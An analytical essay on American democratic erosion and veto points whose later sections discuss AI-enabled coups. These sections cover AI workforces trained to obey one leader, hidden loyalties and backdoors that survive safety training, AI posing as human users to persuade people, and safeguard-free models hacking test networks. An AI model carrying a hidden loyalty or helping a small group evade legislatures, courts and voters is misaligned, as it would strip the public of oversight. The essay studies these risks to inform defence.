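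The Court has been more willing to let the president control the executive branch. This matters because leaders often erode democracy by replacing independent officials. In an ECPS interview, *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, Huq partly blames the Court for the erosion.

As in South Korea, some of the most effective resistance came from people who declined to cooperate. In September 2025 a federal prosecutor in Virginia resigned under pressure after he failed to bring charges against Letitia James, New York's attorney general and an opponent of Trump. His replacement obtained an indictment. In November a judge dismissed it because the replacement's appointment was unlawful, and two grand juries of ordinary citizens then refused to indict James again. The first prosecutor's reluctance delayed the indictment by only a few weeks because Trump could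 replace him, whereas Trump could not choose the grand jurors.

Some Republicans refused as well. Trump wanted Indiana to redraw its congressional districts to give his party two more seats. In December 2025 the state Senate rejected the plan by 31 votes to 19, with 21 of its 40 Republicans voting against it. But Republican legislators in Texas had already redrawn their map as he asked.

### Have the American checks failed?

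Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2025), in *The Price of American Authoritarianism*, argue that the checks have failed so badly that the United States is no longer a full democracy, though they think the opposition can still win. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) more cautiously found clear signs that the president was following the path of leaders who dismantled democracies elsewhere. Ginsburg and Huq (2026), in *How to Save a Constitutional Democracy*, call democratic erosion "eminently feasible" under the Constitution and warn that autocrats tend to be more dangerous the second time they hold power.

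People who think the checks held can point out that the president lost major cases, mostly obeyed the Supreme Court, and then lost the Senate in an election. Weyland's prediction that American democracy would survive looks better after November 2026 than it did a year earlier, but some of the reasons he gave in 2020 don't describe 2025 well. He wrote that Republican politicians kept their distance from Trump and that Trump was unusually respectful of court rulings.

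Both sides have a case because they judge different things. Checks failed to prevent many unlawful acts, and often stopped them only after people had lost jobs or been deported. But the opposition could still fight back by campaigning and winning seats, which Venezuela's opposition can no longer do. Elections did more than Congress to preserve that opportunity.

The midterms end one party's control of the whole government. From January 2027, Democrats will chair the Senate's committees, which can demand documents and testimony, and will be able to reject the president's nominees without any Republican votes. If Levinson and Pildes are right, Congress should become a much stronger check on the president.

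A Senate majority has limited power. With 56 seats, Democrats are 11 short of the 67 votes needed to convict an impeached president or override a veto when every senator votes. If officials ignore a subpoena, Congress normally has to ask the Justice Department to prosecute them, or go to court and wait. The legal scholar Gregory Elinson doubts that divided government makes Congress defend its powers consistently. He studied the impeachments of Clinton and Trump and attempts to reform immigration, health care and Social Security, and concluded that disagreements within each party often hinder this.

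Even an opposition that halts democratic erosion may not be able to undo the damage. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* (Kaufman 2025) compared countries that had halted erosion and found that few, if any, had regained their earlier quality of democracy. A Democratic Senate can refuse to confirm more of Trump's judges, but it cannot remove those already on the bench without Republican votes, and it cannot reverse the immunity ruling.

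## Can a democracy protect minorities with fewer veto points?

A Swedish government can pass most laws with a majority in a single chamber, and no president can veto them. If minorities depended on vetoes for their safety, they would be in far more danger in Sweden than in the United States. Harvard political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt think a democracy needs strong limits on majorities in a few areas and is better off without such limits elsewhere.

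Levitsky and Ziblatt's *When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025) sets out a test for countermajoritarian institutions, the rules or bodies that limit what an electoral or legislative majority can do. It argues that individual liberties should stay beyond a majority's reach, including free speech, freedom of conscience, the right to vote and equality before the law. The democratic process should too, because a party that wins one election might use its power to make the next one unwinnable for its opponents. Juan Perón won Argentina's presidency fairly in 1946, but his supporters in Congress then impeached three of the five Supreme Court justices and made it a crime to "disrespect" the government. By 1951 the opposition could no longer compete on equal terms.

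Whoever wins the most votes should govern, and a majority of legislators should be able to pass any law that doesn't affect civil liberties or fair elections. Thailand's Senate failed this part of the test in 2023. A coalition led by the Move Forward Party held 312 of the 500 seats in the elected chamber, but 250 military-appointed senators also voted on the prime minister, and the coalition didn't get the 376 votes it needed.

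### Which American limits pass?

Levitsky and Ziblatt accept a bill of rights in principle, because its purpose is to protect individual liberties. They object only when judges strike down ordinary laws that threaten neither basic rights nor elections, as the US Supreme Court did with limits on working hours in the early twentieth century.

The test is harder to apply to money in politics. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court ruled that banning companies and unions from spending independently on elections violated free speech. Supporters think the ruling protected a liberty, while critics think the law it struck down protected the democratic process. Levitsky and Ziblatt say majorities should not be able to override either, so their test can't settle this dispute, which matters a great deal for capture by small groups.

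Giving every state equal votes in the Senate fails the test. California has almost 70 times as many people as Wyoming but the same number of senators. The rule doesn't single out vulnerable people either, because a member of a small sect who lives in Wyoming has far more weight in the Senate than one who lives in California.

Drutman (2020) points out in *The Senate Has Always Favored Smaller States* that giving each state two senators has always favoured small states but did not help Republicans until recently. *The Conservative Policy Bias of US Senate Malapportionment* reweighted senators' votes by state population in 804 important votes between 1961 and 2019, and found that equal representation of states shifted the results towards what Republicans wanted. The calculation assumes the same senators and the same votes, although a different rule would have changed who ran and what the Senate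 voted on.

In November 2026 the Democrats went from 47 Senate seats to 56. They won in Kansas for the first time since 1932, according to *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026). But rising fuel prices and an unpopular president helped them, and a rule that favors one side matters most when an election is close.

Levitsky and Ziblatt say a minority veto could be justified if it protected basic rights or the democratic process. The filibuster also fails that test, because senators routinely use it on ordinary bills and its civil rights record is poor. The 21 least populous states had about 11 percent of the population at the 2020 census, and their senators could in principle block most bills. Those senators would rarely all act together, since they represent states as politically different as Vermont and Wyoming.

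Politicians in both parties, including President Trump, want to end the filibuster. *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen made it an issue in his campaign to lead the Senate Democrats, which he lost on December 1. *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (Independent Voter News, 2026) suggests that the change might have little effect until 2029, because Trump could still veto whatever a bare majority passed.

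The Electoral College fails too, because it gave the presidency to the candidates who came second in the popular vote in 2000 and 2016. In 2024, Trump won both the popular vote and the Electoral College. Helmke and Paine note that the extra electors for small states decided the 2000 election but not the 2016 one. The bigger factor in 2016 was that nearly every state gives all its electors to the statewide winner, so Trump's narrow victories in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin counted as much as landslides would have.

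That difference matters for reform, because states can change how they award electors without amending the Constitution. Thomas Koenig accepts the test in Persuasion's *Tyranny of the Minority*, a review of Levitsky and Ziblatt's 2023 book of that name, but would change only rules that need no amendment, including the filibuster. He argues that the Constitution holds together a nation without a common ancestry, so changing its structure would change what the country is. This seems exaggerated, since Americans took the choice of senators away from state legislatures in 1913 and remained the same nation. His practical point is stronger, since amendments need the approval of three quarters of the states, and the Constitution bars depriving a state of its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

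### Protecting people who could overthrow democracy

Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks critics of these rules take stability for granted. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast estimated in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (2012) that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 would fail within sixteen years. Weingast argues in *Capitalism, Democracy, and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (2015) that a democracy survives only if it limits the stakes of politics, so that any group strong enough to overthrow it expects to do better by accepting defeat than by fighting.

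Suppose landowners have wealth of 100 and have just lost an election. They expect to keep 20 if they accept the result. Backing a coup would leave them with 50 on average, allowing for the risk that it fails, so they back it. If the constitution guarantees that they will keep at least 60, they do better by accepting the result.

Weingast's example is Chile, where landowners feared for their property under the elected socialist president Salvador Allende and supported the military coup of 1973. The example is awkward because Chile already had many checks. Allende had won with about 36 percent of the vote, and his opponents controlled both chambers of Congress. He used existing laws and decrees to take over many farms and companies. In August 1973 the lower chamber accused him of breaking the constitution, and the armed forces overthrew him three weeks later.

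Weingast could answer that the checks failed to limit the stakes because Allende got around them. But another chamber or a higher threshold for passing laws would hardly have reassured the landowners, since Congress was already on their side.

In *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, Rodriguez and Weingast (2025) recommend protecting "constituencies with the power to disrupt the constitution", which are by definition powerful. A small sect can't organise a coup, so the constitution can survive without its loyalty. In the segregated South, this reasoning would have favoured concessions to white Southerners, who were much better placed than their Black neighbours to disrupt the country. The argument may still be right about what makes a constitution last, but it gives vulnerable minorities no protection of their own.

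### The Nordic countries and New Zealand

Levitsky and Ziblatt reply that many democracies have removed such limits and remained stable. In 1911 Lord Lansdowne predicted that if the House of Lords lost its veto, no British institution would be safe from the majority. New Zealand abolished its upper chamber in 1950, and Denmark, Sweden and Norway later did the same. Finland's single-chamber parliament used to let a third of its members postpone most bills, but it ended that power in 1992.

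All five countries score well in Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), which scores countries out of 100 by adding up 25 ratings of political rights and civil liberties. For 2025, Finland scored 100, and Sweden, Norway and New Zealand scored 99 each. Denmark had 97 in the 2024 scores that Levitsky and Ziblatt cite. The United States scored 81 for 2025, down from 93 in 2005. Freedom House blamed the latest fall partly on a president acting alone and partly on gridlock in Congress.

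These scores show that a country can be very free with few veto points, but not that having few veto points is what makes it free. Hungary also has one chamber, and its score fell from 93 to 65 over the same twenty years. Switzerland has two equally powerful chambers and frequent referendums, yet the EIU, an Economist Group research firm, ranked it eighth in the world for democracy in 2025 and the United States 34th. Japan, which has two chambers, scored 96 on Freedom House's scale, according to Taiwan News.

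Levitsky and Ziblatt's five countries have other advantages. They are rich, and all use proportional or mixed elections, so several parties usually have to agree on a law. In Tsebelis's terms, those parties may be veto players even though the constitution gives them no veto. But a prime minister can often replace a difficult partner with another party, whereas nobody can replace a hostile second chamber between elections.

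Levitsky and Ziblatt list other things that lower the stakes of politics, including modest inequality, strong conservative parties that can win elections, and the freedom of rich people to move their money abroad. The ability to move money protects a powerful minority without any constitutional safeguard. Sweden abolished its wealth tax in 2007 partly to keep capital in the country.

Strong courts may explain part of the Nordic record, but they can't explain New Zealand's, because judges there cannot strike down an act of Parliament. A simple majority in Parliament could repeal the Bill of Rights Act. Changing a few election rules, including the voting age and the maximum term of Parliament, requires the support of three quarters of the members or a referendum. Even that protection depends partly on restraint, because a simple majority could legally repeal the clause that sets this requirement.

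Courts elsewhere also need outside support. Journal of Democracy's *How Courts Survive Democratic Backsliding* (2026) looked at 25 countries or periods in which democracy was eroding and found that judges stayed independent only where legislators, protesters and international institutions were ready to defend them. *How Courts Undermine Democracy* (2026) adds that a person or group that controls the choice of judges can capture the court. A country that replaced its vetoes with a powerful court would therefore need to divide the power to appoint judges.

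It is also hard to tell cause from effect. The Nordic countries may have been able to abolish their vetoes because they were already stable and nobody expected a coup.

### How small groups fare there

A high national score is weak evidence of how a country treats a small group. In 2021 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that two wind farms violated Sami reindeer herders' right to practise their culture. The turbines kept running, and the herders reached settlements only in 2023 and 2024.

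New Zealand's single-chamber parliament has taken rights from Māori and given some back. In 2003 a court let Māori groups seek ownership of parts of the foreshore and seabed, but Parliament passed an act in 2004 that stopped them from doing so. The dispute led to the founding of the Māori Party. The party later helped keep a different government in office, and in 2011 that government repealed the 2004 act and restored a limited version of the claims. In 2025 another government made those claims harder to win.

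A second chamber might have stopped the 2004 act, but it might also have stopped the repeal. A party whose support the government needed helped the Māori in 2011, much as McGann's theory of shifting alliances predicts. The events of 2025 show that such a gain is insecure when the government no longer needs that party.

Some countries have rules that make a majority reconsider without giving a minority a veto. Rogers and Bisarya recommend waiting periods and opposition rights that work this way. In Sweden, ten members of parliament can move for a one-year delay to a bill that restricts certain rights, and only a five-sixths vote can pass it sooner.

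When Denmark abolished its upper chamber in 1953, it let a third of the members of parliament call a referendum on most bills. In 1963 the opposition used this power against four land laws, and voters rejected all four. Landowners and others who disliked the laws could force a vote, but they had to persuade a majority of voters. The referendum rule works well against a powerful minority but would not help an unpopular sect.

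### When a protected minority tries to entrench itself

Helmke and Paine explain that Weingast's bargain can work or backfire, depending largely on whether a rule protects whichever party loses or always favours the same one. An independent court can restrain any government. Losers accept defeat because the court limits what they can lose, and winners respect the court because they may need it after the next election. Both sides stay loyal as long as neither is sure who will win. Helmke and Paine cite a study of democracies from 1975 to 2015 that found limits of this kind were correlated with democratic survival, though this does not show that the limits caused it.

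A rule that always favours one party helps stability only if that party could otherwise overthrow the constitution by force. In Chile's first election after military rule, the centre-left won 55 percent of the vote and most of the elected Senate seats, but nine senators appointed by the outgoing regime gave conservatives a majority. Some scholars think such guarantees helped persuade General Augusto Pinochet to give up power. Chile abolished the appointed seats in 2005, when a coup had become much less likely.

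In the example of the landowners, the guarantee of 60 was worth giving because they could expect 50 from a coup. If the army becomes loyal and they can expect only 10 from a coup, they would accept an election result that left them with 20. The guarantee no longer adds any stability, but the landowners still have it and can use it to block its own repeal.

Helmke and Paine think the United States is in this position. The extra weight of small states now favours Republicans, but neither party could plausibly take power by force. They mention the 2021 attack on the Capitol but don't regard it as a viable way to gain power. Readers who think Helmke and Paine are too confident that force would fail will find Weingast's case stronger.

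The advantage can also tempt the favoured party to extend it by rigging the rules. Politicians normally hesitate to do this because their opponents may retaliate once back in power. If one party is less able to retaliate, the other has less reason to hold back. Democratic voters are concentrated in cities, so Republicans drawing House districts can easily pack them into a few seats, while Democrats find it harder to do the same to Republican voters. The House passed bills in 2019 and 2021 to have independent commissions draw the districts in every state, but the bills failed in the Senate, where rural states have extra weight.

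Democrats have been better able to retaliate than this account suggests. After Texas Republicans redrew their map in 2025 to gain seats, California's voters approved a new map designed to give Democrats about as many. To do this, they had to set aside the map drawn by the state's independent commission, giving up a fairer way of drawing districts.

### Is majority rule the core of democracy?

Michael Meyer-Resende (2026), who runs the Berlin organisation Democracy Reporting International, agrees in *What Institutions Truly Subvert Democracy?* that authoritarian politicians abuse countermajoritarian rules, but he thinks Levitsky and Ziblatt put too much weight on majorities. Federal countries may give their states equal votes in good faith, to join different communities, and other countries may have good reasons to choose plurality elections or an independent central bank. He would judge a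 democracy by widely accepted legal standards, such as the rule of law, strong rights, and free and fair elections that give the winners real power.

His argument seems weaker on central banks. Levitsky and Ziblatt had listed them as countermajoritarian but noted that they are justified differently, as guardians of public goods. It is less clear how a central bank fits the rule that elected majorities should make ordinary policy.

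In *Guarding Against Minority Rule*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2026) accept that democracy needs some limits on majorities. They object to arrangements that systematically let a partisan minority block or govern the majority, including extreme inequality between states' votes and courts that keep vetoing ordinary laws.

Both sides would condemn the Thai Senate, because the winners of the 2023 election did not get real power, but they can still disagree about the American one. Under Meyer-Resende's standard, giving each state equal votes could be acceptable if elections are fair and courts protect rights. For Levitsky and Ziblatt, fair counting within each state isn't enough when a party can win most of the votes nationally and lose the chamber. The filibuster is harder to judge by Meyer-Resende's standard, because people can disagree about whether a party with 56 of 100 seats has real power if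 it can't pass most of its bills.

They also still disagree about plurality elections, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins the seat. In India, the Bharatiya Janata Party won a majority of seats in 2014 with 31 percent of the vote. Meyer-Resende considers such systems one legitimate choice among several. Levitsky and Ziblatt think they have become dangerous, because up to a third of voters in many Western countries support far-right parties. Under proportional elections, such a party usually has to share power. In Britain or Canada, a far-right faction that took over the main conservative party could win a majority in parliament and govern alone.

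## How would concentrated control of advanced AI weaken these checks?

Even a party that controlled every branch of government would need many civil servants, police officers and soldiers to carry out its orders. Constitutions don't list this dependence as a check, but it can matter most when the written checks are failing, as in South Korea, where soldiers carried out President Yoon's orders half-heartedly. If AI could do the work of civil servants, police officers and soldiers, a leader would need far fewer of them to cooperate.

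Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger. It concerns AI that can control robots and outperform the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking, persuading people and planning political strategy. If such AI needed no more computation than a human brain, a company could probably run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. Davidson and his colleagues thought the AI of April 2025 was far too limited to help much with a coup.

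They use "coup" to mean both a sudden seizure of power by force and an elected leader's gradual removal of one check after another. They worry most about heads of state, senior military officers and the heads of the few companies that develop the most capable AI.

### Three ways to need fewer people

One risk is that developers could train an AI workforce to put a single leader's instructions before everyone else's, and perhaps before the law. Human employees have consciences and fear prison, so a leader who wants them to do something illegal has to persuade them.

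A leader could acquire such a workforce without planning a coup. Forethought describes a scenario in which a government quickly buys robot soldiers because a rival country is doing the same. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. Davidson said in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, that robots trained simply to obey the president might be legal in the United States. He thought this would violate the spirit of the Constitution, though its text does not mention robots.

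Another risk is a hidden loyalty, where a system appears to serve its buyer or the law but actually serves somebody else. The head of an AI company might replace most of the staff with obedient AI and have it build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Those systems would help design later ones, perhaps including some that the armed forces use. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, an American AI company, and elsewhere showed that a behaviour deliberately hidden in a model could survive standard safety training. They did not show a lasting loyalty to a particular person, but their result shows that ordinary testing can miss what a developer has hidden.

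The remaining risk is that a few people have access to much better AI than everyone else. Few organisations can afford to develop the most capable systems even now. A government might also merge the leading projects for national security, and companies are likely to withhold their most dangerous systems from the public and even from most employees. Whoever still had access to these systems could use them to outmanoeuvre opponents, break into their computers or design new weapons.

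These risks can reinforce one another. A president with exclusive access could ask the AI how to get loyal systems adopted throughout the government, and a company head could use it to make a hidden loyalty harder to detect. But Davidson told AXRP that a president might not need exclusive access, because the plan is obvious to anyone who can get the robots to obey. He was less sure that exclusive access would be enough without loyal systems in the army or the government.

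### What each check relies on

To check a leader, a legislature needs members who will vote against the leader, information about what the government is doing, and time to act on it. AI would leave members their votes but could deprive them of information. They learn about abuses largely from officials who testify or leak documents, and a department that used AI for most of its work would have few such officials. The legislature could also be too slow to respond. The US Senate can spend most of a week ending a debate, while an executive with millions of AI workers could issue and enforce new orders every hour.

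Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* 78 that courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and must rely on the executive to carry out their rulings. Officials comply partly because a judge can fine or jail an individual who disobeys. If AI carried out a policy in place of officials, a judge would have fewer people to threaten with these penalties. A leader could also use AI to find new legal grounds for a policy faster than judges could reject the old ones. Even without that advantage, Trump took less than a day to find new legal grounds for his tariffs.

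The civil service acts as a check mainly because its members may refuse orders. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused. A third official dismissed the prosecutor, so the refusals did not stop Nixon, but they alarmed Congress and the public, and he resigned ten months later. If an AI system had carried out the order, Congress and the public would not have had that warning.

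Repression also takes a lot of staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers, in a country of about 16 million people. AI could do much of the reading and listening, so a government could manage with far fewer people. Forethought adds that a government with plenty of cheap AI labour could selectively prosecute its opponents for offences it ignores when others commit them.

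Armed forces can stop a coup by refusing to join it, but each member has to guess what the others will do. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power* (2014) by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and so side with whoever they expect to win. A small force can therefore succeed if it looks like the winner early on. Forethought cites a 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, carried out by 60 soldiers, and a 1981 coup in Ghana carried out by ten. By the same logic, a leader might need the loyalty of only a tenth of a country's military AI if designers had built the rest to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

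If each person whose help a plot needs has a 1 percent chance of refusing and exposing it, independently of the others, then the more people the plot needs, the more likely it is to be exposed.

| People the plot needs | Chance that nobody exposes it |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90 percent |
| 100 | 37 percent |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 23,000 |

People influence one another, so a large plot is safer for its leaders than it would be if each member acted independently. But a thousand copies of one AI system are hardly independent, and if one would obey an unlawful order, the others probably would too. This similarity could also help the public, because copies that developers had trained well to refuse such orders might be more dependable than soldiers, who have obeyed many coup leaders.

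Elections check a government only if voters have a fair idea of what it has done, officials count votes honestly, and losers leave office. A leader could use AI to find out which messages persuade which voters, or to replace the staff of an electoral commission. Even if the opposition won, removing a leader who refused to go would still depend on the armed forces.

The press relies on insiders who will talk and on readers who can tell a true report from a false one. AI could reduce the number of insiders and make convincing fakes easier to produce. But it can also help a small newspaper search millions of documents that it could never have paid people to read.

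All these checks depend partly on the government's need for citizens' work and taxes. In his interview, Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians after discontent spread through much of society. Strikes and boycotts work because a country runs badly without the people who take part. If AI and robots could keep power stations, ports and hospitals running, a strike would do much less damage to the government.

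AI therefore threatens people's power to refuse more than it threatens overseers' access to information or their time to act. Overseers can also use good AI to gain information and save time, but they can't use it to give a dismissed official another chance to refuse.

### What Madison assumed about small factions

*Federalist* 10 says that a majority can defeat a minority faction "by regular vote". This works only if the faction has to accept the result, which Madison could reasonably expect in 1788. In *Federalist* 46, he estimated that the largest standing army the country could support would have 25,000 or 30,000 men, and that nearly half a million armed citizens in the state militias could oppose it. The side with more votes would probably also have won a fight, so a small faction that lost an election had little to gain from fighting.

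In *Federalist* 43, Madison asked whether the smaller party in a state might have "a superiority of pecuniary resources, of military talents and experience" and so win by force. He thought it absurd to predict the result of a battle from a census or an election. He answered that the other states could come to the majority's rescue. That might work in a single state such as Rhode Island, but it would not work against a faction that had taken over the national government, because the states would have no stronger government to call on.

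His estimate of the army's size depended on how many people a country could spare from other work. An army of robots would depend on factories and electricity instead, so a group could gain military strength without adding people.

*Federalist* 10 also relies on distrust among a majority's members to keep them from acting unjustly. The same kind of distrust has protected the public from small groups, because even a dictator has needed thousands of helpers, any of whom might expose the plan. A leader who needed only AI systems would not face this risk.

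So Madison's claim about voting depends on a fact about labour that he had no reason to question. A powerful minority could block laws without winning a vote, but to govern against the majority it needed many people to work and fight for it, and those people could withdraw their help.

### How power could concentrate without a coup

Power could also shift to a small group gradually, without anyone intending to seize the state. Workers earn about half of the world's income, roughly $50 trillion a year, according to figures that Forethought cites. If AI did much of their work, a large part of that money would go to the owners of AI systems, chips and robots instead. Those owners would have more to spend on campaigns, lobbying and media, and workers would have less bargaining power.

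Taxes on individual incomes and payrolls have supplied more than four fifths of US federal revenue in recent years. A government that could instead draw its revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to keep ordinary people productive and content, and might come to resemble one funded by oil. The political scientist Michael Ross reviewed the research in 2015 and concluded that oil wealth tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its voters could insist on a share of the money.

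Other democracies could also tax AI profits and pay the money out to citizens, but that would take new laws, which any veto player could block. If one did, checks and balances would protect a status quo that was becoming more unequal each year, and the people who gained from it could afford to lobby whichever veto player was easiest to persuade. A country with fewer veto points might respond faster, but a leader who controlled the new wealth would also face fewer obstacles there.

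Voters may also find it harder to understand what their government is doing. "Centinel" complained in 1787 that complicated government hides who is to blame. AI could make policy more complicated and lead it to change more often. As Madison warned, frequent changes favour people who can keep track of them. Anyone with a good AI system could now keep track, so cheap public access might reduce this advantage, while exclusive access would increase it.

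Davidson told AXRP that Elon Musk was altering the instructions of Grok, his company's chatbot, so that it promoted political views Musk liked. The company blamed one episode, in May 2025, on an unauthorised change. Either way, a very small number of people could change what millions of users read about politics. Newspaper owners have long had some of this power, but they needed journalists to write the articles, and readers could all see the same page.

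An elected leader could use these changes to weaken checks step by step, much as Orbán weakened them in Hungary. Replacing tax inspectors with AI would look like a way to save money, and so might replacing prosecutors' staff or the clerks at an electoral commission. Because the process would be gradual, opponents would have no single moment at which to resist. In Weyland's study, elected leaders ended democracy only when a rare opportunity had made them hugely popular. A leader who needed fewer willing helpers might do so with less popularity, although there is no case yet to test this against.

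### What AI could do by December 2026

Outsiders have measured hacking better than any other ability that a small group might use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading systems by having them attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the institute's hardest network so far, which had no deliberately planted way in. The two models, both from OpenAI, broke in without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

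Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. However, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency still told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

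The testers had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore warns that the results don't apply to the versions the public can use. But the version without safeguards is more relevant to the risk of a coup, because the people in charge of a company or a government project are the most likely to have it.

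Other tests also showed rapid progress, with limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard tasks, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the most difficult category. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Before releasing Astra, the company said the model's early results were too strong to rule out that level.

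These results make one part of the argument much more credible than it was in April 2025. A small group with such a model could plausibly break into organisations that only a large team of experts could once have breached. But to rule a country, the group would also have to keep its access while defenders fought back, and get officials, soldiers and the public to obey. Although hacking into an army would not give the group control of soldiers who make their own decisions, it would be far more dangerous if robots had replaced most of them.

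There is less evidence about other abilities. Davidson mentioned an experiment on Reddit in which AI posing as human users was more persuasive than nearly all the people it was compared with. But winning an argument online is easier than changing how a country votes. He expected AI to become skilled at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics, because a computer can check a proof quickly, while the results of a political plan may take years to appear and have many causes.

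### Would rivals, overseers or slow governments prevent it?

No developer has a secure lead, which is a strong objection to forecasts of exclusive access. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that an OpenAI model had matched the Anthropic model that first completed AISI's earlier simulation. In 2025, models that anyone can download and run were 6 to 10 months behind the leading systems on cyber tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the gap had since narrowed, but cautioned that these models might not match the latest jumps in capability. If several companies and the public have similar AI, none of them can easily overpower the rest.

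Davidson replies that a short lead may grow. He estimates a 40 percent chance that, once AI can do all the work of AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in four months. A company four months ahead would then have a huge advantage. This is a forecast, and rivals might still keep pace if their own research had also sped up.

Rivalry restrains a president much less than it restrains a company, so the objection is a strong answer to worries about a company takeover but a fairly weak one to worries about a presidential takeover. A president who wants obedient robots doesn't need a technical lead, only the authority to decide whose orders they follow. Competition for government contracts may even make it harder for companies to refuse a president's demands.

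Overseers could use AI too. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, asked why other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop a plot. Legislators could use it to check every government contract, judges to get through urgent cases faster, and security experts to look for hidden loyalties. Forethought accepts that if everyone had these abilities, it would be hard for a small group to take over a country, because others could keep it in check.

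But detecting a plot doesn't stop it. Davidson answered that opponents could not install their own software on government robots, and that their AI could recommend a decision but would have no legal authority to make one. Overseers' AI would therefore help most before loyal systems were in place, when a legislature could still refuse to fund them. Afterwards, it might keep legislators informed but do little to help them stop the plot.

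A robot army would also face physical limits. It would need factories, chips, fuel and repairs, and would be hard to hide from satellites and suppliers. Davidson himself said that a coup using newly built weapons, rather than loyal AI already placed in the existing armed forces, relied on some of the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence. He also doubted that a company could easily control a modern military through AI systems secretly loyal to it. Hundreds of specialised systems would run different equipment, and contractors and officers already looking for foreign spies would inspect the designs.

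These limits make a sudden takeover by a company look unlikely for now, but they offer less protection against a government that already owns the bases and factories. Small forces have often been enough for a coup, so a leader might be able to stage one before robots had replaced most soldiers.

Governments may also adopt AI too slowly for any of this to happen soon. Armies test new equipment for years, agencies still use decades-old software, and laws often require a human official to sign a decision. Forethought agrees that full automation will take time and that armed forces will be cautious. But it expects that fear of falling behind a rival country will push them to move faster, especially in a crisis.

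Slow government adoption of AI gives legislators time to decide whom military AI should obey, though they may not use that time. It also makes the government less able to supervise the companies that make AI.

Filan suggested another obstacle, which is that anyone who can train an AI system to hide its true loyalty has reason to fear that it is hiding something from them too. The head of a company has a comfortable life and might not risk it on a system with even a 5 percent chance of betraying its maker. Davidson replied that companies might already be releasing systems with that much risk, and that adding a hidden loyalty need not increase it much. He accepted that a plotter would have to get the AI into the armed forces before rival companies did, so fear of losing control of it might make some plotters hesitate.

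### How likely is it?

Davidson told AXRP he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, but called the number "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would use it to gain some influence. He was less sure that anyone would attempt an outright power grab, or that it would succeed.

To illustrate, he gave each of two uncertain steps about a 40 percent chance, for a combined chance of 16 percent. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since a company and a president offer separate routes. Adding two 16 percent routes would give 32 percent, about three times his original answer. Historical records can't narrow this range because nobody has ever had AI of the kind he describes. The estimate is best read as one well-informed person's judgement that the danger is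 unlikely but not remote.

Davidson and his colleagues also think that precautions could make the risk very low if work on them starts early. He considers China and Russia more vulnerable than the United States because their leaders have already removed most of the checks that might keep them from putting loyal AI in charge of the state. In a democracy, a legislature or a court might still prevent that, but it would have to act while the government still depended on people.

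## Do existing checks reach those who control advanced AI today?

Most limits in the US Constitution bind governments, not private companies. The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", and the Fourteenth forbids states to deny anyone due process or equal protection. A researcher fired by a state university for criticising it in public could bring a constitutional claim, but a researcher fired by an AI company for the same reason could not.

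The Constitution restricts private parties in a few cases. The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery whoever practises it. Courts will also treat a company as part of the government if it does something that only governments have traditionally done, such as running an election, but selling access to a chatbot doesn't meet that test.

Constitutional limits on the government already apply, but limiting a company often requires Congress to pass a new law, which any veto player can block. In 1883 the Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment did not let Congress ban racial discrimination by hotels and theatres, because their owners were not the state. Congress banned it in 1964 by relying on its power over interstate commerce instead, but the bill's supporters first had to defeat a filibuster.

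Companies can also use the Constitution against the government. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, count as speech. He argues that any scheme for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

The main checks on a developer are therefore statutes, regulators, lawsuits, competitors and its own staff. Competition mostly helps customers, who can switch to another company's model. It does much less for people who are harmed by a company's models but never dealt with the company.

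Four American disputes in 2026 tested these checks. Some people fear that AI companies are becoming too powerful for any government to control, while others fear that a president will use powers over them that Congress never granted.

### A voluntary scheme and a compulsory letter

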